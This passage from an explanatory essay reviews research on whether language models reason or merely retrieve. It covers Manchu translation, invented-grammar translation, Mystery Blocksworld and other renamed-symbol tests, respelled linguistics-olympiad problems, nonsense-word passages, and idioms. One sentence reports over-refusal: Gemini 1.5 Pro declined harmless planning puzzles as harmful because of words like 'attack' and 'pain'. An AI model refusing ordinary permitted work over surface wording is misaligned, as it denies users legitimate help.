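Pei, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages*, more completely separated searching from translating. They worked with Manchu, an official language of China's Qing dynasty that is now close to extinction. A program split each Manchu word into its stem and suffixes, looked these up in a dictionary, and found ten similar sentences with their translations. The model received all this along with the original sentence and had to write the English translation.

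Given only the Manchu sentence, GPT-4o scored 3.4 BLEU. Dictionary entries raised this to 7.4, and adding suffixes and common phrases raised it to 7.6. Ten similar sentences raised the score to 8.8, while ten random ones had hardly any effect. Grammar excerpts selected for their relevance to the sentence added less than 0.1 at best. Asking the model to analyse the grammar step by step made the translations worse, because it relied on its own mistakes in the analysis.

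These scores are very low, partly because BLEU penalises paraphrases. For *ereci julesi gurgu elgiyen*, the reference translation was "From there onwards beasts were plentiful". The translation "From this point forward, wild animals are abundant" scored 5, although it is almost entirely right apart from the tense.

Larger models translated better even when another program gave them the relevant text, which suggests that finding the text was not most of the work. The scores of Meta's Llama 3 models rose from 0.3 BLEU with 1 billion weights to 6.3 with 70 billion, and DeepSeek-V3 reached 12.4. Some of the smallest model's failures came from ignoring the instructions rather than from poor language skills. But the larger models were also better at using the material, which sometimes left real choices open. For example, the program listed two analyses of *tere*, which can mean "that" or be a form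 of the verb "to sit", and the model had to decide which one fitted the sentence.

Manchu has a long written history, so the models might have learned some of it in training. To remove this advantage, Pei and colleagues enciphered the language, much as other researchers have respelled linguistics-olympiad puzzles. They replaced each vowel with the next one in the series *a, e, i, o, u*, going back to *a* after *u*, and each consonant with the next consonant. *Gurgu*, the word for a wild animal, becomes *hasha*. They enciphered the Manchu in the dictionary and example sentences but left the English unchanged, so the entry for *hasha* still gave the right meaning.

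All the models tended to do worse on the enciphered version, which suggests that they knew some Manchu. But the drop was small for all except DeepSeek-V3, which may have seen more Manchu in its Chinese training text. Most of the translating therefore depended on the prompt. However, the cipher changes only the spelling. Manchu also suits this method because its suffixes are easy to separate from its stems, so a language with less regular word forms might give a different result.

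### Translating by rule alone

The Kalamang and Manchu prompts that worked best contained examples to imitate. *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (Petty, Goe and Linzen, 2026) tested translation without examples. The researchers invented pairs of languages and gave the model only a word list and the rules for building sentences in both languages. The model could not have seen the words in training because they were new. Each sentence also had a known correct translation, so the researchers could require an exact match instead of counting shared characters.

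Their method uses a paired grammar, in which every rule has a version for each language. Here is a simplified one, with words from a grammar that Petty and colleagues print:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Sentence} &\to \langle \text{Subject Predicate},\ \text{Predicate Subject} \rangle \\
\text{Predicate} &\to \langle \text{Verb Object},\ \text{Object Verb} \rangle \\
\text{Subject} &\to \langle \text{Name},\ \text{Name} \rangle \\
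\text{Object} &\to \langle \text{Name},\ \text{Name} \rangle \\
\text{Name} &\to \langle \textit{sirlob},\ \textit{zatpuj} \rangle \\
\text{Name} &\to \langle \textit{livhuj},\ \textit{vacfaq} \rangle \\
\text{Verb} &\to \langle \textit{rofxew},\ \textit{tuvrol} \rangle
\end{aligned}$$

The left side of each pair of brackets belongs to the source language and the right side to the target language. The source language puts the subject first, so in *sirlob rofxew livhuj*, *sirlob* is the subject, *rofxew* the verb and *livhuj* the object. The target language puts the predicate before the subject and, within the predicate, the object before the verb, so the order is object, verb, subject. Using that order and replacing each word with its translation gives *vacfaq tuvrol zatpuj*.

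Translating each word without changing the order would give *zatpuj tuvrol vacfaq*. That is also a grammatical sentence in the target language, but with the roles reversed, so that *livhuj* acts on *sirlob*.

The full grammar also lets one sentence contain another. With English words in place of the invented ones, "Ann thinks that Bob sees Carol" becomes "that Carol sees Bob thinks Ann". The model has to apply the same rule to the inner sentence and then to the whole sentence.

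Petty and colleagues tested three sizes of GPT-5 and three of Google's Gemma 3, and allowed them to reason in writing before answering. In the main experiment, the source language put the verb before the object and the target language put it after. The table shows the percentage of sentences that a model translated with no mistakes at all:

| Rules in the grammar | 57 | 117 | 837 | 4,037 | 8,037 |
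|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.7 | 97.9 | 91.2 | 75.0 | 48.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 97.5 | 94.6 | 57.5 | 8.3 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | 4.6 | 2.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

The largest Gemma model, with 12 billion weights, got no sentence fully right.

GPT-5's results with the smaller grammars are strong evidence against the search claim. No document contains these sentences or their translations, and the prompt has no translated sentence to adapt. The model can look up the words, but it has to work out their order by applying the rules. It probably learned how to apply such grammars from textbooks on linguistics and computer science, but as with the slope formula, applying a method to a new case goes beyond rewording its source.

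### What goes wrong in the larger grammars

Petty and colleagues conclude that models struggle to apply a larger set of rules. The word "rules" is a little misleading, because the count includes every pair of words. The printed grammar has 57 rules, 26 for sentence structure and the rest for words. Judging by their sizes, the larger grammars seem to keep the same structure and add thousands of nouns, verbs, adjectives and names. If so, the models mostly struggle to find words in a very long list.

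GPT-5's mistakes fit this explanation. The most common were choosing the wrong word in the target language, leaving a source word untranslated, and omitting a word. This counts against the search claim, because GPT-5 could handle the grammar but had trouble finding the right words.

Exact match is also a harsh standard. A model that gets each word right 96% of the time will translate only about half of all 17-word sentences without a mistake, since $0.96^{17} \approx 0.5$. With the largest grammar, GPT-5 got 48.7% of sentences exactly right but scored 91 on chrF++. A system can therefore get a high chrF++ score while making many small mistakes, which is a reason for caution about the Kalamang scores too, because nobody can check those sentences as strictly.

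Longer sentences were harder, but perhaps only because they gave the model more chances to make a mistake. GPT-5 got 95% of sentences of around 5 words right, and 73% of those of around 36 words. If it had a constant 1% chance of making an error at each word, it would get about 95% and 69% right.

Petty and colleagues also report that differences in word order between the languages have a negligible effect. This is true of GPT-5 but not of the small models. With about 4,000 rules, GPT-5 got 47% of sentences right when the word order stayed the same, 53% when the verb moved to the end, and 46% when the order was fully reversed. With the smallest grammar, GPT-5-nano scored 89%, 12% and 8% in the same three cases. In the last two, it still produced the right set of words about 80% of the time, so it was evidently looking up the words and often failing to rearrange them. That is close to what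 the search claim describes, but the larger models did more than look up words.

Verb endings seemed to cause far more trouble. In some versions the verb changed to match its subject, as "walk" becomes "walks" in English. With the smallest grammar, GPT-5 got 99.6% of sentences right when neither language had this rule, but only 40% to 45% when one or both did. GPT-5-mini, a weaker model, got almost exactly the same scores, and the two models' scores stayed close as both fell with larger grammars. Since the models differ in ability, their similar failure rates may be due to the sentences or the scoring.

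With small grammars, changing the script of the target language made little difference, except when Hebrew included vowel marks. GPT-5 got 99.6% of sentences right in plain Hebrew letters and none with the marks. Petty and colleagues think that models struggle to write sequences of characters that are rare in their training text. Another possible explanation is the scoring method. A computer can store the marks on a Hebrew letter in more than one order, and an exact comparison counts a different order as an error unless the program standardises the order first.

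The number of rules can't fully explain the falling scores either. GPT-5-mini got 1.3% of sentences right with 8,037 rules in the main experiment, but 68% with 10,000 rules in the experiment on verb endings, when neither language had such endings. Petty and colleagues also note that their invented languages are simpler than real ones, because each word has a fixed counterpart and the grammars have little of the ambiguity of ordinary speech.

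Grammars with more complicated structure seem to be harder for models. In *RELIC*, Petty, Hu and colleagues gave models randomly generated grammars with up to 500 structural rules and asked only whether a string of symbols obeyed them. All the models, including OpenAI's o3, did little better than guessing on the larger grammars. They did not write longer reasoning for harder problems, and often gave up on a correct method and guessed. The researchers ran the tests in spring 2025, before GPT-5 came out.

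GPT-5's success with invented languages does not show that models can learn a real language from its grammar book. Aycock and colleagues tested a lightweight model from 2024 on explanations in ordinary prose, while Petty and colleagues tested a stronger one on rules in a formal notation, so either difference could explain the better result. *Reasoning over Grammar* (2026) still describes dictionary entries as consistently helpful for real languages, but says models cannot use grammatical explanations effectively. *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (2026) tries to change this by rewarding models during training for making better use of the materials in the prompt. The paired-grammar results include no model newer than GPT-5, which dates from August 2025, so they don't show how much newer models have improved.

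## Does performance survive when familiar words are replaced?

GPT-5 could translate between invented languages because the prompt supplied all the words and rules. In symbol replacement, researchers apply the same idea to tasks that models already do well. They keep a problem's structure but swap its familiar words or letters for unfamiliar ones. A model that was matching the wording should then fail, while one that was working from the structure should do about as well as before.

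Write $s(x)$ for the correct solution to a problem $x$, and $r$ for a consistent renaming, such as calling every bishop in a chess problem a teapot. The renaming leaves the rules alone, so

$$s(r(x)) = r(s(x)).$$

If "bishop takes knight" wins the original game, "teapot takes knight" wins the renamed one.

A loss of accuracy after renaming supports the version of the search claim in which models copy word for word. But the most permissive version also allows transliteration, and a consistent renaming only maps symbols to symbols by rule. A model with these abilities would undo the renaming, find the stored solution, and apply the renaming to it, losing very little accuracy. A large loss therefore counts against the permissive version as well as against the view that models reason in general terms.

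A defender's one good reply is that a model cannot undo a renaming unless it knows what the new names stand for. Experimenters can check this by putting the key to those names in the prompt.

### A planning puzzle in disguise

In Blocksworld, an old puzzle from research on automated planning, a single hand moves blocks between stacks on a table. The solver has to list the moves that turn one arrangement into another. *PlanBench* (2022), a set of planning tests for language models, includes versions that replace the names with misleading words or random strings. The best known is Mystery Blocksworld, whose name comes from an earlier planning puzzle by Drew McDermott. It uses this key:

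| Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|
| Pick up a block from the table | Attack |
| Put a block down on the table | Succumb |
| Take a block off another block | Feast |
| Put a block on another block | Overcome |
| The hand is empty | Harmony |
| The hand is holding the block | Pain |
| Nothing is on top of the block | Province |
| The block is on the table | Planet |
| One block is on another | Craves |

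The prompt states all the rules in the new words. For example, an object can be attacked only if "province" and "planet" are true of it and there is "harmony", and afterwards "pain" is true of it instead. Suppose object *b* craves object *c*, and the goal is for *c* to crave *b*. The solution is to feast *b* from *c*, succumb *b*, attack *c*, and overcome *c* from *b*. In plain words, this means taking *b* off *c*, putting *b* down, picking up *c*, and putting it on *b*. An ordinary planning program treats the two versions as the same problem because it doesn't use the meanings of the names.

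Language models did very badly with the misleading words. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) tested three early models, and the best found the shortest plan for 8 of 600 problems. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, repeated the test with much larger models on puzzles of three to five blocks. Llama 3.1 405B solved 62.6% of the plain puzzles and 0.8% of the disguised ones. None of the ordinary chat models reached 5% on the disguised set. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer at all, on the grounds that a reply would be harmful, presumably because of words like "attack" and "pain".

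Valmeekam and colleagues also tried a prompt that explained every replaced word and suggested solving the problem in terms of blocks, then translating the answer back. GPT-4 solved 10% of the puzzles with this prompt, compared with about 35% of the puzzles in their original wording.

This result is a problem for the permissive version of the search claim. GPT-4 could solve a third of the plain puzzles, and Valmeekam and colleagues point out that models of its kind are good at converting one format into another. But GPT-4 could not reliably combine the two by finding a solution and then re-expressing it, which is what the search claim describes. Valmeekam and colleagues take the collapse in performance as a sign of approximate retrieval. That explanation fits, provided that the retrieval depends on familiar wording and that transliteration does little to help.

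### Changing the rules

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) created eleven "counterfactual tasks" by changing the rules of familiar tasks instead of the names. One was addition in base nine, where 25 + 37 is 63 instead of 62. Others used a version of the programming language Python that counts list positions from one instead of zero, and chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped.

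GPT-4 and the three other models that Wu and colleagues tested did better than chance on most of the altered tasks but consistently worse than on the usual ones. To check that the models had understood the change, the researchers also asked much easier questions about it, such as which number follows 18 in base nine (20). They concluded that models have some general skill at these tasks but also rely on procedures that work only under the usual conditions.

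These losses mean something different from the losses in Mystery Blocksworld, because respelling can't turn the stored answer 62 into 63. A model that only finds and transliterates text should do badly here, so the partial success counts against the claim that models only search and copy. The evidence isn't strong, because textbooks cover base nine and some real programming languages count from one.

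### What reasoning models changed

Language models did very poorly on Mystery Blocksworld until OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024. Valmeekam and colleagues found that it solved 97.8% of the plain puzzles and 52.8% of the disguised ones. In case the disguise was in the training text, they made a new one from random strings such as "j4gv801gnu2it0yj", and o1-preview still solved 37.3%. In a second planning domain, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports 94% with plain names and 52% with disguised ones. o1-preview also had trouble with long puzzles even when the names were plain, solving only 23.6% of those that needed at least 20 moves.

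In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) ran a harder test on newer models. They generated 360 new tasks in eight planning domains, including a Blocksworld with up to 477 blocks, and then replaced every name with a random string. A separate program checked each plan.

| Model | Solved with plain names | Solved with random strings | Loss |
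|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 6% |

The best conventional planning program solved 234 tasks, with or without the familiar names. So by 2026 one language model could do about as well as a specialised planner on problems with every meaningful word removed.

A loss of 6% fits a general method, but it also fits the permissive search claim if the model recognises the disguised puzzle and maps the names back. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) gave a smaller reasoning model, QwQ-32B, the same four-block puzzles under 15 disguises. The model did map the names back when they were random strings. In its written reasoning, it identified the puzzle as Blocksworld and translated the terms directly, needing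 about 2,000 tokens instead of the usual 15,000 to 20,000. Some version of the disguised puzzle was probably in its training text.

The reasoning of Gemini 3.1 Pro allows a better check. Corrêa and colleagues found that the model regularly identified four of the eight disguised domains and never identified the other four. If its success had depended on recognition, it should have lost far more in the domains it did not recognise. By their domain scores, it lost seven tasks in each group, going from 104 solved tasks to 97 in the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the others. Individual domains moved in both directions (Transport went up from 30 to 34), so small differences mean little, but there is no sign that the model's success depended mainly on recognition.

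The model may well have learned its methods from the training text. In Blocksworld it often put every block on the table and then built the target stacks, which is a well-known strategy. But applying that strategy to a new arrangement of blocks, under names the model has never seen, produces a plan that no document contains. As with the slope formula, searching and copying alone can't explain this.

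Kharlapenko and colleagues also examined QwQ-32B's internal representations as it reasoned. In the disguises that it did not recognise, its representation of "attack" gradually became more like those of the words that meant "pick up" in other disguises. The change levelled off after about 7,000 tokens. When the researchers took these later representations from successful attempts and inserted them early in new ones, accuracy rose from about a third to as much as 43%. The model apparently formed and used representations of the actions that did not depend on their names. The ordinary model on which QwQ-32B was built showed much the same change when it read QwQ-32B's reasoning, so reasoning models may differ from ordinary ones mainly in writing enough text to benefit from this change.

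Not every recent model does well when familiar words are replaced. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash solved 97% of Mystery Blocksworld problems and GPT-5.4 only 33%. GPT-5.4 was also weak at planning with ordinary names. It solved 49% of delivery problems with those names, but only 7% when they were replaced with misleading ones. These scores are rough, because each run had only 50 problems and a language model graded the answers.

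In the same study, GPT-5.4 converted the problems into a formal notation and corrected its mistakes over several rounds, and a conventional program then did the planning. Together they solved every Mystery Blocksworld problem. So GPT-5.4 could re-express the disguised problems, but it lacked a way to find the plan on its own.

### Respelled languages

In *LingOly-TOO*, Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2026) replaced letters instead of words. They started with 82 problems from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school pupils. Each problem gives some words or sentences in a language the pupils are unlikely to know, with translations, and the pupils have to work out the rules and translate something new. But a language model may already know the language and can then translate without working out the rules, as GPT-5 can with Welsh.

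Respelling the language removes this advantage, but a careless respelling can make the problem impossible. One problem uses the Turkish suffix meaning "without", whose vowel depends on the last vowel of the word it attaches to. After *e* or *i* it is *-siz*, and after *o* or *u* it is *-suz*. *Ev* (house) gives *evsiz*, and *tuz* (salt) gives *tuzsuz*. Swapping *e* with *o* and *i* with *u* gives *ovsuz* and *tizsiz*, which follow the same pattern. Swapping only *e* with *o* gives *ovsiz* next to *tuzsuz*, which breaks the pattern. Khouja and colleagues therefore wrote rules by hand for which letters could be swapped in each problem. They left people's names and recognisable loanwords unchanged. Two medallists from the international competition checked a sample of the respelled problems and confirmed that the same reasoning still solved them.

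When researchers respelled each problem in up to six ways, the best models' score for exactly correct answers fell from about 59% to 48%. GPT-5 scored highest on the respelled problems, with 81% on the easiest level and about 31% on the hardest. Its results were inconsistent across respellings of the same question, and its score fell to 29% when the researchers counted only its worst result for each question.

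About four-fifths of the best score therefore survived. To find out how much of it could come from prior knowledge, Khouja and colleagues asked the questions without the information needed to solve them. GPT-4o got 8% right in the original spelling, partly by translating straight into languages it knew. In the respelled versions it got 2%, and only 1% once they excluded questions answered by a digit, a single letter or yes or no, which are easy to guess. Llama 3.3 70B did about as badly. The researchers did not run this control on GPT-5, but if prior knowledge helped it as little after respelling, nearly all of its 48% came from working on the material in the prompt.

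### Why accuracy falls

A model that loses accuracy after a respelling may have been relying on something it had memorised. Khouja and colleagues got access to five problems from 2025 before they were published, and the models they tested lost about as much accuracy on those as on past olympiad problems, which are online. Memorised answers therefore can't explain the loss, but knowledge of the language can. The largest losses were in well-known languages, with scores falling by 59 percentage points on a Japanese problem and on a Finnish one. Among the harder problems, the loss tended to be greater for languages with more speakers.

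Awkward tokens could produce the same pattern. A familiar word is often a single token, but a respelled one breaks into unusual fragments. A widely used language has more to lose in this way. Khouja and colleagues tested this with a multilingual model, Aya-23-35B, by separating the letters of every word, either with dashes or by making each letter its own token. These are the percentages of correct answers:

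| How the text was split | Original spelling | Respelled |
|---|---|---|
| Normal tokens | 8.7 | 5.0 |
| Dashes between letters | 5.1 | 4.5 |
| One token per letter | 5.3 | 3.5 |

If unusual fragments were the main problem, removing them should have helped with the respelled text. It didn't, and Khouja and colleagues conclude that tokens are not the cause. That seems right, but the evidence is limited because it comes from a model that got fewer than one answer in ten right. The dashes also reduced the advantage of the original spelling from 3.7 points to 0.6. The model probably recognises a familiar word by its usual tokens, so this test cannot fully separate the effect of the tokens from the effect of what the model remembers about the word.

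Respelled problems may also be harder for anyone to solve. Khouja and colleagues gave six of the easier problems to 172 people, each of whom saw either an original or a respelled version. People scored 5.7 percentage points lower on the respelled versions. On the same problems, the models scored 8.6 points lower on average, and the reasoning models scored 5.8 points lower, about the same drop as for people. The people's drop cannot be explained by a search through training text. Six easy problems are a small sample, and there is no human comparison for the models' larger losses on difficult problems. Even so, this control does more than any other to weaken the usual inference that a drop in accuracy shows a lack of reasoning.

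Part of the difficulty is working out the rule. When the researchers supplied the solution steps for two problems, the average score of four models on the respelled versions rose from 66% to 76%. Models can struggle with unfamiliar rules even when no familiar version could interfere. In *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning*, Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama (2025) found that models did worse on very simple artificial languages than programs that only count short sequences.

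Mystery Blocksworld's new names are real words with meanings of their own, a complication that respelling avoids. QwQ-32B solved 96% of the plain puzzles, but between 5% and 47% of the disguised ones, depending on the words. Kharlapenko and colleagues found that the model did worst with pairs of words that suggest opposite actions, such as "open" and "close", and with sets of words from a single subject, such as gardening. It did better with unconnected words. If losing the familiar names were the only problem, all the disguises should have been about equally hard. The model seems to have had trouble ignoring what the words normally mean, which is a different problem from having nothing stored to find.

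### Nonsense with no key

All these puzzles define their new terms or illustrate them with examples. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas gave models passages containing nonsense words, without definitions or examples, and asked for a translation into English. A program had replaced most of the content words in each passage with invented ones that an English speaker could pronounce. It kept the word order, words like "the" and "with", and endings such as *-ing* and *-ed*. It replaced a repeated word with the same invented word each time, so a reader can see that a word recurs without knowing which word it is.

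On its own, "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" could mean almost anything. Earlier in the passage, a woman does something "up" to another zawk and then does something "down", which would fit pulling up a chair and sitting down. Given the whole passage, models translated the sentence as "He dragged a spare chair". The original sentence, from an unpublished text, was "He dragged a second chair".

Success with a published text would prove much less than success with an unpublished one. Models identified Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky" even after the researchers had replaced nearly all its distinctive words with "BLANK". They retrieved the poem from the pattern of the little words that remained. Since a search need not depend on content words, only success with texts from outside the training data can count against the claim that models only search and copy.

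The researchers therefore also used a sports report on the day it appeared and a forum post from the same week. In the sports report, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly turned "dwoiseed 88 plonges for 884 spelchs" into "had 88 receptions for 884 yards". It also recovered a one-year, $12 million deal. But it replaced the Steelers with the Giants and the Dolphins with the Eagles, and it turned a warning about seven mediocre years into praise for steady growth.

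The forum post asked whether a Dutch bacon sold with the sandwich meats was safe to eat raw. OpenAI's o3 produced a question about whether the flavouring MSG was safe to eat in the United States. It kept the shopping trip, the tasting at home and the contradictory advice online. When the researchers restored only the word "Netherlands", o3 produced a question about eating Dutch smoked beef raw.

The models evidently fill the gaps with whatever is typical of such texts. For example, Gemini 3 Pro received a passage on American law with every content word blanked out. It restored the general rule that federal law overrides state law, but replaced the original example, about labels on hearing aids, with one about cigarette packets. It also correctly filled one of the blanks with "Massachusetts". The model may have memorized the name, since the passage had been published. But the name and the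 cigarette example may both have come from a 2001 US Supreme Court case over cigarette advertising, which Massachusetts lost partly because federal law took priority.

A defender of the search claim could therefore say that the model finds the most similar familiar story and adapts it. This explanation fits the details the model got wrong quite well, but it is less convincing for those it got right, because the order of events in the forum post came from the prompt, and the model had to work out the role of each nonsense word before it could tell which stories were similar.

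Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas call this pattern matching, by which they mean that each phrase allows many meanings and the phrases around it rule most of them out, much as the rest of a sentence makes a blurred word readable. This is different from looking up a passage. Their evidence so far is mostly chosen examples, plus a plot of how similar the translations of 150 passages were to the originals, so it is hard to say how often the method succeeds. The examples do show that a model can recover part of a new text's meaning when most of the words a search would normally use are missing.

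## Are idioms looked up or worked out?

The nonsense passages were hard because their words were unfamiliar. In an idiom such as "play it by ear," every word is familiar, but the individual meanings don't combine to mean "improvise." That meaning is a convention that people have to learn and store, so if language models look anything up, they should look up idioms.

Correctly translating a well-known idiom such as "it's raining cats and dogs" is therefore not evidence against the search claim. But idioms show how hard it can be to put content into another language's customary phrasing, a step the claim takes for granted.

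Even people may not understand idioms by memory alone. Dankers, Lucas and Titov (2022) describe three theories of how people understand them in *Can Transformer be Too Compositional?* According to one, people try the literal meaning first and reject it if it doesn't fit. According to another, they retrieve the figurative meaning directly. A more recent theory combines the two, so that people process the phrase as a whole and word by word at the same time.

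### One idiom, four tasks

Researchers test several abilities with idioms, and a model can have one without the others. The simplest test is completion, in which a model sees "let the cat out of the" and has to supply "bag". A model can do this by remembering the wording, without understanding what the idiom means.

A model may instead have to tell whether an idiom is used figuratively or literally. For example, "let the cat out of the bag" is figurative when a guest mentions a surprise party, but literal when a vet opens a carrier. Remembering the idiom is not enough, because the words are the same in both cases. *Rolling the DICE on Idiomaticity* (2024) therefore presents each idiom in both kinds of context.

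A third task is to explain what the idiom means (to give away a secret). *When Words Don't Mean What They Say* (2026) sets this task for 100 Bengali idioms, with instructions in Bengali. The last task is to find an equivalent in another language, such as the French *vendre la mèche*, literally "to sell the fuse". The two idioms share no image, so a model has to know both or have a source that pairs them.

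### How a model completes an idiom

*Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms* (Haviv, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) tests models on phrases chosen so that they could be completed only from memory. Only one word could complete each phrase, whatever the context, and identifying that word had to require the whole phrase. "Crying over spilt" meets both conditions, since someone going by sense alone might continue with "wine" or "water". "It's raining cats and" fails the second, because "cats" is enough to suggest "dogs". Removing short idioms and those with a guessable last word left 814 English idioms. GPT-2's "large" version completed 48% of them, and the larger version of BERT, an older kind of model that fills in blanks, completed 38%.

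A model computes its next word in a series of layers, each of which adjusts a list of numbers. Haviv and colleagues converted the list after every layer into provisional probabilities, using the model's own final step:

$$p^{\ell} = \text{softmax}(E h^{\ell}).$$

Here $h^{\ell}$ is the list after layer $\ell$, the table $E$ turns it into a score for every word in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The researchers could therefore track how the model's answer developed from layer to layer.

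When a model completed an idiom correctly, the right word emerged in two phases. In the early layers it rose from thousands of places down the ranking to near the top, but its probability stayed close to zero. In GPT-2 large, the probability was still below 0.1 at layer 20. It then rose steeply and ended above 0.6. For idioms that the model got wrong, and for ordinary sentences from Wikipedia, the phases were much less distinct, and the chosen word ended with a probability of about 0.2.

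Haviv and colleagues tested whether the early layers mattered by interfering with GPT-2 medium as it completed 100 idioms it had memorised. The feed-forward part of each layer adds up many small contributions to the answer, and they set all but the ten largest to zero in up to three neighbouring layers at a time. This often changed the answer when done in early layers, but rarely in late ones. They conclude that the model stores and retrieves memorised phrases in its early layers.

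The two phases are reasonable evidence that recalling a fixed phrase differs from composing a sentence. The interference results are less convincing, because the researchers tested only memorised idioms. Interference that included the first layer changed every answer, but damage there might well ruin any prediction. Completing "crying over spilt" also shows only that a model has memorised the words.

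### Translators that took idioms too literally

Programs built only for translation used to translate idioms too literally, which is the opposite of the mistake we would expect if they only searched and copied. Dankers and colleagues studied neural translators from English into seven European languages, using about 37,000 sentences that contained 1,482 idioms. When a sentence used its idiom figuratively, the translators rendered it word for word between 76% and 82% of the time, depending on the language. The researchers' program counted a translation as word for word if it contained a literal translation of one of the idiom's key words, and the remaining translations weren't necessarily right.

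If these translators had mainly recalled stored translations of whole phrases, they should have been especially good at common idioms. Instead, they built the translation from the parts of the phrase.

The idiomatic translations that did occur were fragile. Dankers and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict from a translation model's internal numbers whether it would translate an idiom non-literally. When they removed the information the classifiers had used, on average between 27% and 40% of the non-literal translations became word-for-word. For "broken new ground", one model had written the normal German phrase *neue Wege eingeschlagen* ("taken new paths"). After the change, it wrote *einen neuen Boden eingeschlagen*, roughly "smashed in a new floor".

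Removing information about how common the idiom's words were did nearly as much damage, undoing the idiomatic reading in 27% to 34% of the translations. The experiment therefore shows that the idiomatic reading was easy to disrupt, but not what it consisted of or where the translator stored its idioms.

### Knowing the meaning without the wording

In *Memorization or Reasoning?*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2025) asked how much a language model's understanding of idioms depends on memory. They collected 64,660 idioms in six languages and gave models five possible meanings for each. Two of the wrong meanings belonged to idioms with similar wording, and the other two were close to the right meaning. A model had to choose correctly three times, with the options reordered each time.

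Separately, the researchers asked each model for the last word of the idiom and counted the idiom as memorised if the model could supply it. These are GPT-4o's results:

| Language | Idioms memorised (%) | Right meaning, memorised (%) | Right meaning, not memorised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 67 | 96.4 | 90.4 |
| German | 50 | 92.2 | 85.6 |
| Chinese | 70 | 93.4 | 80.0 |
| Korean | 26 | 83.3 | 72.9 |
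| Arabic | 27 | 81.0 | 73.9 |
| Turkish | 35 | 85.9 | 72.4 |

The four models in the main comparison did about 4 to 16 percentage points better on idioms they had memorised. So remembering the wording helps, but models do well without it. If the rates in the table hold for all the Korean idioms, about seven in ten of GPT-4o's correct answers were for idioms it could not complete.

That does not mean it worked those idioms out. A model may have read an explanation of an idiom often enough to keep the meaning but lose the exact words, as Chiang's blurry copy would. Haviv and colleagues also caution that a wrong completion doesn't prove that a model hasn't memorised the idiom. The models' memorisation rates are not comparable, because the two smaller models passed if the right word was among their five most likely candidates, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 had to produce it in one of five attempts.

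Kim and colleagues looked for reasoning more directly by asking the models to rate, from 1 to 5, how far each idiom's meaning follows from its words. The models gave higher ratings to the idioms they understood. In English, GPT-4o's ratings averaged 2.69 for idioms it understood and 2.09 for those it got wrong. This may be a sign of reasoning, but familiarity can also make an idiom seem more transparent than it is.

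Better evidence is that adding an example sentence raised every model's accuracy, most of all in Korean and Turkish, where the models had memorised relatively few idioms. Written reasoning gave mixed results. QwQ-32B did best in all six languages when it reasoned before answering. Asking Qwen2.5-32B, the ordinary model it is based on, to think step by step in the idiom's own language helped only in Korean and Turkish. Kim and colleagues conclude that models combine memory with inference, which resembles the combined theory of how people understand idioms.

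### How often translations go wrong

Choosing a meaning from a list is easier than translating the idiom in a sentence. *Evaluating LLMs on Chinese Idiom Translation* (Yang, Dou and colleagues, 2025) collected 900 English translations by nine systems, including GPT-4, GPT-4o, Google Translate and several Qwen models. The Chinese sentences came from news, Wikipedia, other web pages and social media. Most of the idioms were old, but the researchers chose text published after the models' release years, so the models were unlikely to have stored translations of the whole sentences.

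Half of the translations contained an error in the idiom. GPT-4 did best, with errors in 28%. GPT-4 and GPT-4o translated over 80% of the idioms in news well, but only about half of those on web pages and 60% of those on social media. Of the 452 errors, 128 were wrong meanings, 105 were partial translations, 90 were literal translations, and 74 were omissions.

These errors suggest different causes. A system that translates 明日黄花 as "tomorrow's yellow flower" instead of "something out of date" has either not stored the meaning or not used it. But a system that described soldiers as "a bit terrified", where the Chinese idiom 惊恐万状 means "extremely terrified", evidently captured the general meaning but not the degree. A literal translation is also sometimes acceptable. In a headline about oil producers and the dollar, the annotators accepted "Xiang Zhuang's sword dance" because the idiom referred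 to the old story it comes from.

If models look idioms up, they should do better on common ones. Yang and colleagues found no such relation. In the 2023 social media sample, nearly all the systems did best on idioms that never occurred in an older collection of posts. This is limited evidence, because each sample had only five sentences per frequency group. The older collections were also only a stand-in for the models' training text, which could easily contain idioms that those collections lack.

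Zaitova, Abdullah and colleagues (2025), in *It's Not a Walk in the Park!*, compared the translation of text and speech, from German and Russian into English. One of their examples is *Es ist mir wurst*, which means "I couldn't care less" and literally says "It is sausage to me". They scored the translations with COMET, a program that compares meanings and gives higher scores to better translations:

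| System (German to English) | News | Idioms |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, from text | 0.894 | 0.768 |
| NLLB, a text translator | 0.884 | 0.675 |
| Whisper, directly from speech | 0.844 | 0.640 |
| Whisper for the transcript, then DeepSeek-V3 | 0.889 | 0.758 |

The last row shows that mishearing was not the main problem. When DeepSeek translated Whisper's transcript, its idiom score was almost as high as when it translated the original text. Human annotators checked samples from the specialised translators and found many literal translations of idioms, especially from speech.

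Some of the drop from news to idioms may be due to the sentences themselves, since the idioms often came in informal dialogue. COMET is also unreliable here. Yang and colleagues found that its scores for full translations correlated at only 0.39 with people's ratings of the idioms.

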